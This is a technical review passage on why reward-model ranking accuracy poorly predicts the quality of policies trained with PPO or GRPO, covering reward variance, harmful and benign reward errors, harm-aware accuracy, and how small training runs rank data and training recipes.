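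How well a reward model ranked the 20 leading models had almost no correlation with how well it trained a policy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, the highest of the nine reward models. But it picked the preferred answer only 57% of the time, the lowest of the nine, and the policy trained with it scored within a point of the worst policy. Errors on single answers can cancel out in a ranking of models, but in training each wrong comparison rewards the policy for the worse answer.

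The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. It is based on nine reward models, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the paper compares more than 70 combinations of metric and category, some of which would correlate well by chance. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but this doesn't show that a high score is harmful. The nine models were chosen partly for their high scores, so their scores covered a narrow range.

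Malik and colleagues tested this with PPO and 17 reward models. Their starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and a version of it trained with DPO averaged 60.3. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting policy. The two result columns below average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | After PPO | Best of 16 |
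|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| The same, but deliberately trained badly | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Same family, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Different family | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them span only 1.2. The order is slightly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.33, but with differences this small that is probably chance. Two of the nine reward models had the same base, data and settings, and their policies still differed by 0.8 points (59.5 and 60.3).

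The design may have made the nine reward models look more alike than they were. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint reached during training, which hides any later decline. All nine had also learned from the same preference dataset, some with a second dataset added, so they may have given similar training signals.

### Picking an answer and training a policy

The three reward models from a different family, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were the best of the 17 at picking answers. As training signals, they were worse than all nine in the first row, and the one with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. They picked from answers generated by the same model that PPO started from, so an inability to judge that model's ordinary answers cannot explain why they trained it poorly.

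Best-of-n is close to what the benchmark measures, because picking the correct answer out of four is best-of-4 and only the order of the scores matters. Best-of-n also keeps the policy near its starting point. If the model gives an answer with probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability at most np. With 16 samples, a one-in-a-million answer can appear at most 16 times in a million.

PPO has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced. After many updates, the policy may write answers that were too rare at the start for any benchmark to include. PPO is also affected by how widely scores vary between answers to the same prompt, which ranking accuracy does not measure. Training also adds its own randomness.

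Training often includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. If moving far from the start is part of why accuracy predicts poorly, a moderate penalty should make it a better predictor. Wen and colleagues found that the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.67 when they raised the penalty from 0 to 0.05. But their main experiment, also with no penalty, gave 0.61, so some of the increase may be chance. The most accurate reward model was also less likely to produce the best policy with the penalty than without it.

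If this explanation is right, accuracy should predict best-of-n results better than PPO results. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a third comparison. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can identify the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 questions has one answer that meets the user's personal criteria and one designed to avoid them, and human raters gave both high marks for general quality. Ma, Gao and colleagues used six reward models to guide a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, by best-of-16 and by PPO, and had a larger model judge the results against each user's criteria.

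The table gives the rank correlations between benchmark accuracy and results. Those for Malik and colleagues follow from their published scores.

| Experiment | Reward models | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues, all | 17 | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| Malik and colleagues, first row only | 9 | 0.61 | −0.33 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

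The first three rows fit the explanation and the last does not. But six reward models are too few to provide strong evidence, since a random order of six would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about one time in four. These figures don't support Ma and colleagues' description of accuracy on their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. The reward model with the lowest accuracy came second in both tests. The most accurate one came first in both, so choosing by the benchmark would have had no regret, but picking the best of six once could also be luck.

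In their results, PPO was much riskier than best-of-16. With best-of-16, every reward model raised the average score from the untrained policy's 0.14 to between 0.18 and 0.23. With PPO, the two best reward models raised it to 0.33, but two others lowered it to below 0.10. One reward model raised the policy's score on lifestyle questions to 0.36 and cut its score on questions about society to 0.02. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, which probably made such extremes more likely.

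The advantage of best-of-n also depends on how the test is set up. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on the policy's own answers instead of RewardBench's, the correlations were 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 for best-of-16, but they used 113 reward models of very mixed quality. They also chose a weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many right that the choice of answer made little difference, so a team with a strong model should expect a weaker correlation.

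### What improves the prediction

The largest improvement in these experiments came from building the reward model on the same model family as the policy. Malik and colleagues tested two reward models that differed only in their starting model. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.6 on the benchmark, and its policy reached 54.5. The one built on Tulu, the policy's own family, scored 68.0, and its policy reached 60.4. Both families descend from the same Llama base model, so even a difference in later training affected the result. Reward models built on a later version of Tulu that had already been through reinforcement learning worked as well as those built on the starting policy.

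The cause is unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own family, but they did not test whether this explains the poor training results. Reward models from a different family than the policy also do not always train it poorly. The InternLM2 reward model that came first for Ma and colleagues more than doubled the score of a Qwen policy under PPO. It came third of nine when Frick and colleagues used it on a Llama policy with DPO. The strongest evidence for the rule is for PPO with Tulu, and it comes from three mismatched reward models and one policy.

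Matching prompts help in two ways. First, the reward model can be trained on the kind of prompts later used in PPO. Two reward models built on Tulu, one trained on such prompts and one not, had nearly equal benchmark scores of 68.0 and 67.1, but their policies scored 60.4 and 57.0.

How well accuracy predicts training results also depends on the prompts in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while accuracy on coding prompts had a correlation of only 0.24 with the same results. Under PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics was only 0.15. They suggest that different kinds of prompts affect each other during training, so a policy's results in one area depend on the reward model's errors in others. They also had a language model reword the benchmark prompts. The more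 prompts it reworded, the worse accuracy predicted PPO results, while predictions of best-of-n results were less affected. A team planning to use PPO should therefore test its reward models on a sample of the prompts it will train on.

More answers per prompt also help, but only a little. Five answers give ten pairs to compare, while two give only one. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, going from two answers to five raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both increases are smaller than the variation between random samples of two-answer tests. When they held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra answers still helped with best-of-n but gave no significant advantage with PPO. Extra answers are worth having when a program can check them, because the extra labels take little extra work.

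The quality of the answers a benchmark compares can matter more than which model wrote them. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and PPO results when it compared very good answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the policy further, so more of the answers the reward model scores during training are good. Benchmarks with obviously wrong answers are therefore better suited to best-of-n than to PPO.

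### A coarse filter or a final choice

One argument for benchmarks is that they screen out bad reward models well. Among the 12 reward models that matched the policy in family and prompts, the rank correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.44, but it falls to −0.33 when the three deliberately bad models are excluded.

| How the team chooses | Regret after PPO (points) |
|---|---|
| At random from the 12 matching reward models | 3.3 |
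| At random from the nine that score above 45 | 0.6 |
| The highest benchmark score of the 12 | 0.9 |
| At random from all 17 | 3.6 |
| The highest benchmark score of all 17 | 6.2 |

Dropping the three low scorers removes most of the expected loss, and ranking the remaining nine does not reduce it further. The filter works only if the team first sets aside the mismatched reward models (last two rows). Otherwise, choosing the highest scorer is worse than choosing at random. Switching benchmarks would not have helped much, because these 17 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and four comparable tests correlate with one another at 0.89 to 0.98.

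The evidence mostly supports sceptics who say that benchmarks cannot choose among good reward models. This matters more when the models come from different developers. The nine good ones in the PPO experiment were closely related, and choosing the worst would have lost 1.2 points. The nine that Frick and colleagues tested came from several developers, and training gave a modest improvement or none, depending on the choice. Accuracy on human votes helped somewhat with that choice, but nobody has yet shown that it would pick the best from a new set.

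A team downloading ready-made reward models is in the second position, and also risks choosing a top scorer from the wrong model family. Malik and colleagues advise such a team to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and rebuild it on their own model, instead of using the finished one. Rebuilding with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data, so a team could rebuild several promising recipes in less than the 768 GPU-hours of one PPO run. The team would still need a PPO run for each shortlisted reward model to learn which one trains best, and differences of about a point between the resulting policies could be noise.

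## Why a reward model that ranks answers well can train a poor model

Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two answers a reward model scores higher. Training with a policy gradient method such as PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are and how often the policy gives each answer. A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy very slowly, while some ranking errors do no damage.

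### How an update moves probability

In the simplest model of policy gradient training, every possible answer y to a prompt has its own adjustable number, its logit. The policy turns logits into probabilities:

π(y) = e^(logit of y) / (sum of e^(logit) over all answers).

An update starts with the policy's average reward on the prompt, V, which weights each answer's reward by the answer's probability. Subtracting V from an answer's reward gives its advantage, A(y) = r(y) − V. The update then moves each logit in proportion to

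π(y) × A(y).

An answer's probability matters because a policy learns from the answers it writes, and it writes an answer with a probability of 1% only about once in 100 samples.

This example uses rewards from a simulation by Shang and colleagues and invented starting probabilities. The average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.8 − 0.79 × 1 = −0.62.

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit |
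|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.016 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.42 | 0.284 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.79 | −0.38 | −0.300 |

The mediocre answer's logit grows about 17.5 times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy samples the mediocre answer 20 times as often and its advantage is almost as large.

A real language model uses the same parameters to compute the logits of different answers, so an update that raises one answer's logit also tends to raise the logits of similar answers. It can also lower the logits of answers that the model represents in an opposite way.

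### Accurate scores that are too close together

If all three rewards in the table were 100 times smaller, their order would be the same, but every logit would move 100 times more slowly. Developers can correct a difference of scale, but it is harder to correct a reward model whose scores vary widely in general but are nearly equal for the answers that one policy writes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*. For a given prompt, it is the average squared distance between the score of an answer and the policy's average score, across the answers that the policy itself would write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

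(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum training time is ten times longer. This bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score. It is only a lower bound, so high variance does not guarantee fast training.

For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues show that some perfectly accurate reward model would train it arbitrarily slowly. They also construct a reward model that trains quickly although it ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. It scores one good answer far above the rest and ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%. These are extreme cases, but they also prove more generally that both fast and slow reward models exist at almost any level of accuracy. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

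A similar example shows why the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to all others. A policy that already writes that answer fairly often gets a clear signal, but a policy that almost never writes it gets nearly identical scores. A second reward model that gives the high score to a different excellent answer could have the opposite effect, even if both policies start with the same average true reward. This might help explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results from reward models outside the policy's family, but they did not measure reward variance.

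Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven rewards. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five of the seven were new reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences. These models differed in how many of their training prompts came with answers generated by the policy itself rather than taken from a public dataset. Another reward was a compressed copy of the true reward, with the same order but smaller gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on the same scale before comparing them.

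| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy-written training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed copy raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, even training directly on the true reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the proxies. Ranking errors cannot explain either result, because the compressed copy and the true reward both order every pair correctly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall.

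After one pass, reward variance had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.54 on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.83. These correlations cover only six reward models, and a random order of six would reach 0.71 about one time in 15. The effects of variance and accuracy also cannot be separated among the five trained reward models, because those with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's own answers. The strongest evidence for the theory is how slowly the two perfectly accurate rewards trained the policy.

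A test with four public reward models showed that high reward variance is not enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own scores. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model to train with also differed between policies.

Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by 100, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling up the scores did not change the pattern. Training estimates each update from a limited sample of answers. If the real differences between scores are small, noise may dominate the estimate, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too.

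### Dividing by the standard deviation

The theorems describe training on unnormalised advantages. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores cancels any constant factor. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same four advantages as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 (about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34), so a reward model that compresses the scores evenly would not slow training. With groups of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the advantages depend only on which answer scores higher. Ranking accuracy measures whether the reward model gets that order right, but on a benchmark's pairs rather than pairs of the policy's own answers.

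Variance can also be low because nearly all the answers in a group deserve the same grade, and dividing by the standard deviation only partly corrects for that. For rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update is proportional to the group's variance without the division, and to its standard deviation with it. If everything else is equal, the update from a group of eight with one correct answer is 44% as large as the update from an evenly split group when neither is divided, and 66% as large when both are. If all eight answers get the same reward, there is no update either way.

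Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards can amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for the normalised update that is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance and to the number of sampled answers. A prompt with a tenth of the variance would need ten times as many answers to keep that minimum the same. The problem is worst for reward models with finely graded but unreliable scores, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a meaningless difference into a full-sized advantage. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

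Removing the division can also cause trouble. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model learned to call software tools from two rewards, one for correctness and one for format. With the division, 76% of its outputs had the correct format, but none did without it, although average accuracy was nearly the same (30% with the division and 29% without). *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) suggests that the division can help because it adapts the size of each step to the prompt.

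With GRPO, low reward variance is therefore more a sign that the updates may be mostly noise than a sign of slow training. The reward model's accuracy in ranking the policy's own answers becomes more important, and the absolute spread of its scores becomes less important.

### Harmless errors and helpful ones

Reward variance measures how strongly a reward model pushes the policy, but not whether the reward model's mistakes push the policy in the wrong direction. Shang and colleagues classify those mistakes by their effect on the true reward.

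| Error in the reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to give the bad answer |
| A common bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best answer | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer other than the best gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Usually benign: the answer does not gain probability |
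| A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Benign: the answer hardly affects the update |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

Errors on unlikely answers are harmless only for a limited amount of training. In the proof, such answers must start below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. If a reward model misjudges a rare kind of answer, the mistake can therefore be serious in a long run even if it is irrelevant in a short one.

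The beneficial error is the most surprising. In the three-answer example, suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the same as the bad one. The average reward is then −0.98.

| Answer | Wrong reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | −1 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.004 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.79 | −0.02 | −0.016 |

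With the wrong reward, only the best answer's logit rises, but the benefit takes time to appear. In the first step, the average true reward grows over 40 times as fast with the correct rewards, because the policy replaces bad answers with mediocre ones. After 400 steps of size 0.1 with the correct rewards, the policy gives the mediocre answer about 99% of the time and the best one about 0.3% of the time. With the wrong reward, it gives the best answer more than 90% of the time. The correct rewards would need tens of thousands of steps to reach that level, but they produce the better policy for roughly the first 350 steps.

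Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer's starting probability, p, is small enough. The time to get past the mediocre answer grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the correct rewards, and at most as fast as p^(−1) with the wrong one. If p is 1,000 times smaller, the first bound grows about 1,700 times and the second 1,000 times. The guaranteed difference between the two times therefore grows without limit as p shrinks, but their guaranteed ratio grows slowly.

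The theorem's conditions are narrow. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, bad answers must have at most 8% of the probability, and the best answer must start below about one in a million. The example above shows the same stall but is outside those limits. If the best and mediocre answers have much in common, though, learning the mediocre one may be a useful step towards the best one, and giving it a low score could do harm.

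Checking reward variance at the start of training would not reveal this kind of stall either. In the example, the initial variance is 0.54 with the correct rewards and only 0.04 with the wrong one. Training stalls with the correct rewards because their variance collapses later, once the model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time.

Partial credit can cause the same problem in practice. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in the same response, one of which might be to start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, half-points could teach it only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some exceptions, half-points succeeded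 and the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward has almost nothing to reinforce if the policy almost never gets everything right. These runs used GRPO, so the risk also exists when advantages are normalised.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the theory into a new measure for choosing reward models. *Harm-aware accuracy* counts a comparison as correct if

highest score of any rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score on the prompt).

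Suppose the policy's average score on a prompt is 2.0, and the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 1.5. This ranking is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because the rejected answer scores below average and training will probably not make it more likely. If the rejected answer scored 2.5, the ranking would be an error under both measures. Harm-aware accuracy takes little extra work, since the team only has to sample some answers from the policy and score them.

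They tested the measure with 13 reward models whose benchmark scores varied widely and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each policy three times with each reward model, for a total of 156 runs. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing reward models by it usually led to lower regret. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

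With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.8, so a modest advantage on any one policy could be chance. But the new measure usually did better across policies, and also when the researchers changed the prompts, the model standing in for the true reward, or the way they judged the results. Both accuracy measures predicted much less well on RewardBench 2 than on the prompts used for training, which supports the advice to test reward models on a sample of those prompts.

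They also tried giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the policy was likely to write. This did not consistently help, so errors on unlikely answers are probably not the main reason accuracy poorly predicts the trained model's performance in these tests. Rankings may contain too little information about the true reward.

Harm-aware accuracy can be misleadingly high if the answers in a test set come from weaker models than the policy. A reward model may score nearly all of these answers below the policy's average, which would give it near-perfect harm-aware accuracy however badly it ordered them. A team should use test answers that are about as good as the policy's own.

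Both Princeton papers simplify their theory by assuming exact updates. Razin and colleagues prove their bound linking training time to reward variance for ordinary language models, but they prove their other theorems only for policies with a separate logit for each answer. Shang and colleagues assume a simple linear model and consider only one prompt at a time. The experiments use small policies, and their true reward is another reward model, which may share some flaws with the ones it is used to evaluate. These experiments support the claim that ranking accuracy is an incomplete measure more strongly than the claim that any particular replacement works.

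### Checking a reward while the policy changes

A reward model that works on the policy's first answers may fail on its later ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, checked for this throughout training. They work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested. The judge, a model of about 26 billion parameters, reads a solution to a mathematics problem and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then left it unchanged.

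They used this probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. They also graded all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during the run against an answer key, but those grades did not affect training. The judge's stated probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average. The figure was 0.141 for a comparison judge that was built on the same underlying model and took its probabilities directly from the model's next-word predictions. The company's judge also ranked answers better. When only one of eight answers was correct, it put that answer first 59% of the time, against 52% for the comparison judge.

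| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Comparison judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random-reward control shows that training alone did not produce the gain. The 95% interval for the difference between the two judges runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, so the better-calibrated reward may not have trained a better policy. One reason may be that in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left almost nothing for better ranking to improve.

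On problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. It still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the gap between their rewards narrowed. With partial credit for correct steps included, right answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 under the answer key. Training with the judge was slower than with the answer key, and final accuracy was 74.1% against 75.3%. The theory of reward variance would predict this, although the difference in final accuracy could be chance. All these results come from one run per reward, on mathematics only, with a judge much larger than the policy.

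### What to measure besides order

Before training, a team can check a reward model on answers from the policy it plans to train. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes how to do this when replacing one reward model with another. The team samples about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, with the sampling settings used in training, and scores them with both reward models on the scale that training will use. With 300 prompts, that is 4,800 answers, fewer than a fifth of the number in one of Agnihotri and Kapoor's main runs.

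The recipe then computes, within each prompt, the covariance between the change in score and any behaviour the team cares about, such as answer length. A positive covariance forecasts more of that behaviour under the new reward model. The same calculation works for quality if a stronger judge can grade the answers. For a single reward model,

covariance of score and quality = correlation × spread of scores × spread of quality,

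where spread means standard deviation. This one number therefore combines how well the scores agree with quality and how far apart they are, which fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that variance and accuracy together predicted better than either alone. If training divides by the standard deviation, the spread of scores drops out, and the correlation is the figure to compare.

Covariance describes only the start of training. In the example with three answers, it is 0.54 for the correct rewards and 0.03 for the wrong rewards, so it predicts which policy improves faster at first but not which one gets stuck. The recipe's advice is to repeat the measurement at checkpoints, on fresh answers from the updated policy. A sharp fall in the spread of scores while quality is still mediocre suggests a stall.

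Labels are most useful for answers that the policy gives often and the reward model scores above the prompt's average, because training will reinforce those answers. A person or a stronger judge can check them for bad answers and for mediocre ones that score almost as high as the best. Mistakes among answers scored below average matter less, unless some of those answers are excellent.

A short trial run with each shortlisted reward model tests everything at once, including the effects of shared parameters and sampling noise. The trial should include a random reward as a control and measure quality independently of the rewards being compared. It can expose a reward model that does not work, but it may not separate good ones. Halfway through Agnihotri and Kapoor's main runs, accuracy was 73.9% with the calibrated judge, 74.8% with the comparison judge and 74.4% with the answer key, and none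 of these differences was significant. On the hard problems, the policy trained with their judge made its entire gain in the second half.

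## Ranking training recipes by small or short runs

Before training a large model, a team has to choose a recipe. The recipe includes the training data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters) and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Trying every recipe at full size would take too much compute, so teams train a small model with each recipe, or stop larger runs early, and use the recipe that performs best for the full-size run. This method assumes that the recipes still rank in the same order as models and training runs grow.

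### Curves that cross

A model's loss usually falls with training compute C along a curve that flattens towards a floor. Suppose two recipes have these curves:

recipe 1: 2.0 + 1.0 C^(−0.1)

recipe 2: 1.9 + 1.2 C^(−0.1).

Recipe 2 has the lower floor (1.9), but it starts further above it.

| Compute C | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.853 | 0.059 |
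| 100 | 2.631 | 2.657 | 0.026 |
| 1,024 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 2.316 | 2.279 | −0.037 |

A team that compares the recipes at C = 1 and trains at C = 100,000 picks the wrong one. Repeating the small runs would not help, because recipe 1 is better at that size. Recipe 1's shrinking lead is the warning sign, but the team can see it only by testing at more than one size.

The team can extrapolate the lead, but small errors can change the predicted winner. Even if the team knows the exponent and only has to extend a straight line through the leads at C = 10 and C = 100, any error in the lead at C = 100 grows almost threefold by C = 100,000. An error of 0.013 would be enough to predict the wrong winner.

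Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found reversals of this kind. They trained models on a scarce corpus of 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) mixed with general web text, and varied the number of passes through the corpus. When the scarce corpus was mathematical text, 16 passes beat 8 in a model of 50 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss 0.104 lower than 16 did. At 520 million, the loss was 0.524 lower with 8 passes, and 0.509 lower in a second set of runs. Because the proportion of web text was fixed, doubling the passes also doubled the training tokens. A team that copied the choice from the 50-million-parameter model would therefore have used twice as many tokens to get a worse large model.

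Their explanation is that longer training lowers the loss while repetition raises it, and that as models get larger, the harm from repetition grows faster than the benefit of longer training. But the direction of the shift depends on the training budget. They cite a study that gave each model a fixed number of tokens per parameter and found that larger models did best with slightly more repetition.

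Studies of data mixtures also differ on whether small runs rank recipes reliably. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best mixture shifts with scale, and that a mixture extrapolated from small runs beat the one that was best for the small models. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) found that predictions from small runs mostly preserved the order of mixtures at 1 million, 60 million and 1 billion parameters, with more uncertainty at the largest size, where it compared only 64 mixtures. For fine-tuning data, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked selected subsets with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.82.

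A team cannot tell from small runs alone which of these situations it is in. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that extending any small-scale result to a larger scale is a separate claim, which needs experiments at that scale.

### How often small runs pick the better dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets and evaluated them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small models also produced the better 1-billion-parameter models.

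Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at full size about 80% of the time. Each small run takes about 2% of the compute of a full-size run, because training tokens were scaled in proportion to parameters. The 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so about 60 pairs were ranked in the wrong order. The 80% average includes easy pairs, so accuracy among the few best datasets could be much lower.

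Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small model sizes and extrapolating it. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. Curve fitting can in principle predict a crossing, where one dataset overtakes another as model size grows, which ranking at a single size cannot do. But it also amplifies errors. They observed frequent crossings in their data and could not easily tell real ones from noise. The high accuracy of ranking at a single size suggests that relatively few crossings changed the final order.

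How well small models predicted the order of the datasets depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they predicted it with 100,000 times less compute than the full-size runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no small model did much better than guessing. A benchmark is useful only if scores differ more between datasets than between repeated runs.

Scoring small models by the probability they assign to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, can help. A small model may fail nearly every programming problem, so its accuracy is close to zero whichever dataset it was trained on, but that probability still varies. Using it raised the share of correct decisions on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. It did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. On some tasks, ordinary accuracy became the better predictor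 once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the full compute.

### Why identical settings can be unfair

All the *DataDecide* runs of a given size used the same training settings for every dataset. This looks fair, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that it tests the wrong thing. In many companies, a data team picks the dataset and another team then tunes the settings for it. The best dataset is therefore the one with the lowest loss under its own best settings:

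best dataset = the D that minimises (lowest loss over all settings λ when training on D with λ).

The researchers compared DCLM, a public web dataset, with a version that had more of its repeated text removed. A 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on DCLM at one common learning rate, but better on the stricter version at a slightly higher one. The ranking reversed on both validation loss and the average score over five benchmarks. Their likely explanation is that DCLM's looser filtering favours smaller learning rates.

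A single training step shows how the learning rate can change the order. For a small learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

−η a + ½ η² b.

Here a measures how well the step computed from the training data matches the step that would reduce validation loss. The second term accounts for the curvature of the loss, which can make a large step overshoot. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 8, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 4.

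| Learning rate | Change in loss, A | Change in loss, B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0096 | −0.0088 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.0400 | −0.0400 | Tie |
| 0.10 | −0.0600 | −0.0700 | B |

At tiny learning rates the curvature term almost vanishes, so the order depends on *a*. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore propose training the small models with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, instead of the typical 3 × 10⁻⁴. The small models learn less, but they are only needed to rank the datasets.

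Their argument has two steps. First, a dataset's loss at a tiny learning rate closely tracked the best loss the same model could reach on it after tuning. Second, the ranking of datasets was almost identical for small and large models when both used tiny learning rates. They also prove that, for random-feature models, a sufficiently wide model with a sufficiently small learning rate will, with high probability, give the same ordering of two datasets as an infinitely wide model. Random-feature models are much simpler than language models, so the evidence for language models is mainly experimental.

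The experiments used 23 recipes: ten mixtures of sources from the Pile (a large public text collection), three existing web datasets, six levels of quality filtering and four levels of deduplication. The researchers tuned the large models separately for each recipe, and the whole project took more than 20,000 training runs.

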